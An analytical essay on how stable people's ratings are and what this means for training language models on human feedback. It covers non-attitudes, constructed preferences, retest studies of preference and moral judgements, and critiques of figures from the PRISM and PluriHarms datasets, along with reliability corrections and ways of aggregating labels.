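Kulesza, Shankar, Wang and their colleagues did not ask anyone to deliberate about what makes a model interpretable, but their methods would be fairly easy to adapt to that question. A doctor could start with a definition that includes short decision trees based on routine measurements and excludes trees that use unfamiliar scores. A system could then show her borderline cases, such as a tree with twelve questions, all about blood pressure and age, and revise the definition using her labels and reasons.

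She could also take a quiz on each tree, as participants did in Lage and colleagues' mushroom study. If she called a tree interpretable but couldn't work out its predictions, she would have a reason to revise her definition, regardless of which trees she saw first.

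## How stable are the answers people give?

A doctor who has settled on a definition of an interpretable decision tree may still apply it inconsistently. She might rate the same tree six out of seven on Monday and three on Thursday. Researchers who want to learn from her ratings need to know why they changed, because different causes need different remedies.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

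The doctor may have misread the tree or clicked the wrong number. This is random error, and averaging several ratings reduces it. Or she may have no opinion about the tree and have given a number only because the form required one. Averaging doesn't help then, because there is no opinion to estimate.

She may also have formed her preference each time she answered, thinking about the tree's length on Monday and its unfamiliar blood tests on Thursday. Or she may have read "interpretable" as "easy to follow" on Monday and as "medically sensible" on Thursday, which clearer instructions could prevent.

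An answer with no opinion behind it is called a non-attitude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. He concluded that many of them had no stable attitude to measure. A weak correlation could also mean that people had changed their minds. Asking three times helps to distinguish the two explanations, because answers further apart in time should agree less if people change their minds gradually, but not if they answer at random.

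Ghafouri and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 work on preference reversals as an example of people constructing preferences while answering. In a preference reversal, people choose A over B but give B the higher value on a numerical scale. For example, suppose one bet offers a 90 per cent chance of $10 and another a 10 per cent chance of $90. Both are worth $9 on average. Someone might choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, perhaps because they focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the prize when pricing. Slovic argued in 1995 that people build their preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than revealing a complete ranking they already have.

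A person could give both of these answers again tomorrow, so repeating the same question wouldn't reveal the conflict. Researchers have to ask in a different way, for instance by having the doctor compare two trees she has already rated.

### Is an olive a fruit?

A classic experiment from 1978 shows that people's answers are less stable when category membership is vague. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 college students, in two separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. For intermediate items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers.

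According to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*, people changed their answers about borderline items up to 22 per cent of the time. If a person says "yes" with probability p on each occasion, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Even the 22 per cent rate could therefore come from people with a clear leaning, each giving their preferred answer about 87 per cent of the time.

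Carelessness can't explain most of the changed answers, because the same students were consistent about whether chairs and cucumbers are furniture. They also knew what furniture was. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. An epistemicist could reply that the boundaries exist but the students didn't know where they lie, which would produce the same answers.

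### Testing the ratings used to train language models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers who train language models on human feedback should find out whether people's answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They recommend four tests. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare a person's answers to different items that involve the same value. For ratings, consistency on repeated items is

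$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x, c_1) - r_a(x, c_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

where X is the set of repeated items, r_a(x, c) is person a's rating of item x on occasion c, and τ is the largest difference that still counts as agreement, such as 15 points out of 100. The bracket counts 1 when the two ratings are that close and 0 otherwise. Ghafouri and colleagues take low consistency on exact repeats as a sign of non-attitudes, and low consistency across wordings as a sign of constructed preferences.

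Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PRISM, people rated language models' responses in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Since PluriHarms has no exact repeats, the researchers used a program to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms.

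The best evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

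These classifications depend mostly on the subject of the conversation. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. But the person may have thought the greeting was fine each time and not known what number to give it. The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose only cases with differences of at least 15 points.

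### Are similar prompts close enough to count as repeats?

Many of the other pairs are poor substitutes for repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. People were rating the responses, so where the responses differed, they may have liked one more than the other. A robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs found 55 per cent of them inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how researchers choose the pairs.

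The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. To build the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Two similar prompts may therefore have been meant to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 pairs of ratings for those prompts differed by more than 15 points in the direction they expected. The 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings include all 106, although these are signs that people were paying attention.

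The three remaining pairs are a fairer test. People's ratings of the two items in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. The figure was 5 per cent for two questions about the education of executives at a bank, and 24.2 per cent for two requests to push a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety measures. One of these requests mentioned ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated one request 100 and the other 0. That gap is hard to justify, but a smaller one could reflect a real difference between ignoring an alarm and disabling a shutdown.

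### What the headline figures measure

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent people flipped the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. These figures don't come from the pairs of similar prompts. They use an inconsistency ratio, which the researchers calculated for each person and each theme, such as privacy:

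$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of person } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of an equally large random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

The prompts within a theme differ, so a person can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Suppose two people rate ten prompts, five about privacy and five harmless, and each would give the same ratings if asked again. The strict one rates all the privacy prompts 100 and the rest 0. Her ratings don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is 0, and her average rating is 50. The lenient one rates only the two worst privacy prompts 100 and the rest 0, so his ratio is about 1.7 and his average rating is 20.

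Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in the data, where people with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings overall (a correlation of −0.65). They concluded that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive, but the example shows that such a correlation could appear even if everyone were perfectly stable.

The 13.2 points are the gap in average rating between the half of people with lower ratios and the half with higher ones. Removing the half with higher ratios would move the overall average by only about half as much. For the majority judgements, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from people with low ratios changed the judgement on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from people with high ratios changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, which is probably where the headline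 figure comes from. Filtering out inconsistent people would then change the judgement on 17 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Even this may overstate the effect in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where replacing a few people can change the majority.

The researchers don't claim that filtering would produce a better reward model. Their proposal to include exact repeats in new datasets is good however large the problem is. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent of a $5,000 rating task would cost $250, and recommend separating each item from its repeat by at least 20 others so that people are less likely to remember their first answer.

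### The random-utility reply

People can contradict themselves and still have a preference. In random-utility models such as Bradley–Terry, each option's value to a person has a stable part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B 75 per cent of the time has a real but weak preference for A. If their choices are independent, two of them will differ with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, so this person will contradict themselves in 37.5 per cent of retests on average.

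Someone with no preference would give the same answer to a repeated comparison half the time. With 20 repeated comparisons, the matching rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the two people, so a few repeats can't reliably tell them apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that learning from weak preferences can be sensible, but object that random-utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude (having no real opinion), or chance variation from the effects of wording and order. This matters most when researchers combine many people's answers. If 20 people firmly prefer A and 80 have no opinion and choose at random, about 60 per cent will choose A. A standard Bradley–Terry model would represent this as a weak preference that everyone shares. If A always comes first and people with no opinion pick the first answer three-quarters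 of the time, the figure rises to 80 per cent.

Letting people say that they have no opinion reduces the first problem, and randomising the order removes the second. More elaborate models can also estimate how consistent each person is, but only from repeated or varied questions. The random-utility reply therefore explains many inconsistent answers convincingly, but retests are still needed.

### Retests after three days and over two weeks

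*Consistency is Key* (2023) systematically reviewed research on language data and found that studies rarely report how well people agree with their own earlier labels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of the kind of comparison used to train language models. Participants compared answers to their own questions, with one answer drawing on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had first called it "slightly better".

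Random-utility models predict this, but the "slightly better" group had only 29 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 32 per cent that didn't match may also include cases where people found the answers about equal the second time. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences, which makes the task easier and leaves out the cases where people are least sure.

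*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger retest, in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks and saw six cases repeatedly, with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

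Stability here means the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice. In the second study, it was at least 99 per cent for the three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent for the three controversial ones. Someone who guessed every time would average about 59 per cent over 20 repeats, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six cases.

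These figures measure something different from the much lower 68 per cent in the three-day retest, so the two can't be compared directly. If someone makes the same choice 86 per cent of the time, two of their answers will match only about 76 per cent of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues also examined why people changed their answers. In all three controversial cases, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one case), so haste is an unlikely explanation. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much each person valued each feature, and found that choices were less stable when the two patients had similar scores (the correlation was 0.43 for the controversial cases). Some of this correlation may arise because the scores were estimated partly from answers to the same cases. Still, the correlation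 and the slower answers together are fairly good evidence that most of the changes came from close decisions rather than a lack of moral views.

Some changes in people's answers follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then did it again months later. The divisions stayed much the same but the labels changed, often because the expert began the same sequence of labels one step earlier or later. With only one expert we can't tell how common this is, but averaging the two sets of labels would hide the pattern.

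For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored some texts for subjectivity a second time. Each person's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (0.678) than with their own earlier ones. They may have come to a more similar understanding of "subjective". However, people had disagreed about many of these texts the first time, so the first scores were probably unusually noisy.

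### How unreliability weakens a correlation

Unstable answers also make it harder to find out whether a measure works. Suppose researchers want to know whether people who understand a decision tree catch more of its mistakes. They observe a rating X, which is the person's true understanding T plus an error e, and a test score Y, which is the person's true ability to catch mistakes U plus an error d. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they add to the variances of X and Y but not to their covariance:

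$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(e), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(T, U)$$

The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from T, so R_X = Var(T)/Var(X). It equals the correlation between two ratings of the same kind when T stays the same and the errors are independent. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Since the standard deviation of T is √R_X times that of X, and likewise for U and Y,

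$$\rho_{XY} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,U)}{\sigma_X \sigma_Y} = \rho_{TU}\,\frac{\sigma_T\,\sigma_U}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = \rho_{TU}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the rating and 0.72 for the other measure, the researchers will observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.72) = 0.48. They might conclude that understanding matters only moderately, when noisy measurement has lowered the correlation. Averaging four independent ratings from each person would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the rating's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. The observed correlation would then be about 0.61.

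The formula also gives a limit on how well any automated score can match people. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated this limit at 0.82, which would correspond to a reliability of about 0.67 for the human results if the automated score had no noise of its own.

Averages over many people can be much more reliable than one person's answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in language models' responses, repeatedly split the human judgements into random halves and compared the overall preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertising and 0.966 for unlabelled advertising. A true correlation of 0.8 between two measures this reliable would appear as 0.78. But a reliable average is little evidence that any individual would give the same answer again.

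The correction fails when the errors are related. For example, a doctor in a good mood might both rate a tree highly and report catching many mistakes. This shared error can make the observed correlation too high, and dividing by √(R_X R_Y) would then raise it further.

### Consistent answers to a different question

People can give reliable answers to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could give the same ratings every week. Similarly, one doctor might always call a tree interpretable when it is short, and another when it uses tests she knows. Both doctors would look reliable on a retest, but averaging their ratings would mix two different measures.

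*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to define a criterion for the people who apply it. A prescriptive approach gives them one detailed definition and treats departures from it as errors. A descriptive approach lets them interpret the term, so their differences are part of what the researcher wants to learn. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT project gave people a video and detailed instructions to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible, while Anthropic researchers mostly let people decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Either approach can work, but a project that leaves the term open shouldn't treat every disagreement as noise.

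To find out how people interpret a criterion, researchers can interview a few of them about how they reached their answers. They can also look for differential item functioning by comparing people who give similar ratings overall and checking whether one group rates a particular item differently. If two groups of doctors rate most trees similarly but only one gives lower ratings to trees with unfamiliar test names, the groups may be using "interpretable" in different senses. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the groups disagree about what the word means or about what they value, so they still have to ask the doctors.

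More specific questions may help too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people agreed more when they compared the form of two responses (average correlation 0.69) than when they compared the meaning (0.45), though meaning may also be harder to judge. A researcher could ask doctors separately whether they can follow a decision tree and whether its questions make medical sense.

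### Majority vote, individual models and distributions

Clearer questions won't remove all disagreement. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that people can give different answers because an item is ambiguous, because they are uncertain, because they genuinely disagree, or because more than one answer is right. Suppose six out of ten doctors call a decision tree interpretable. Researchers can record the majority's answer, model each doctor separately, or keep the 60–40 split.

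A majority vote works well when there is a correct answer and people make independent mistakes, as when they check whether a tree's prediction is right. For the borderline tree, a majority vote gives the label "interpretable", just as it would if all ten doctors had agreed, so the algorithm learns a sharp boundary that isn't in the doctors' answers.

Modelling each doctor separately keeps the views of the four who disagree, and suits a hospital that can give different doctors different trees. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual people significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings. Demographic and psychological traits helped much less, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. An individual model therefore needs the person's own answers, and if those answers are unstable,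 it may reflect how the person leaned that day rather than a lasting view.

Keeping the distribution means training the algorithm to predict the share of doctors who say "yes". If that share is q and the algorithm predicts p, a standard loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so the best prediction for the borderline tree is 0.6. If a majority vote set the label, q would be 1 and training would push p towards 1.

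The distribution of people's answers can be stable even when individual answers aren't. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 items that others had already rated. Their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, and at 0.97 when another 30 people saw slightly different wording. The distributions didn't differ significantly in either case. But estimating a distribution requires many answers. When about half of people would choose an answer, the standard error of the estimated share is about 22 percentage points with five people and 10 with 25. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements per item to estimate distributions.

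For borderline cases that may have no correct answer, the distribution of answers is the best record to keep, because it doesn't require the researcher to invent a correct one. But it doesn't show how firm each person's answer is. A 60 per cent share could mean that six doctors firmly say "yes" and four firmly say "no", or that all ten are unsure and each says "yes" 60 per cent of the time. If the question were repeated exactly, every doctor in the first group would give the same answer again, but only about 52 per cent of the second group would. Repeating a few of the trees would show which is closer to the truth. If the doctors are firm, a hospital could offer them different trees or ask what they disagree about. If they are all unsure, there is little to personalise, and someone has to decide where to set the cutoff.
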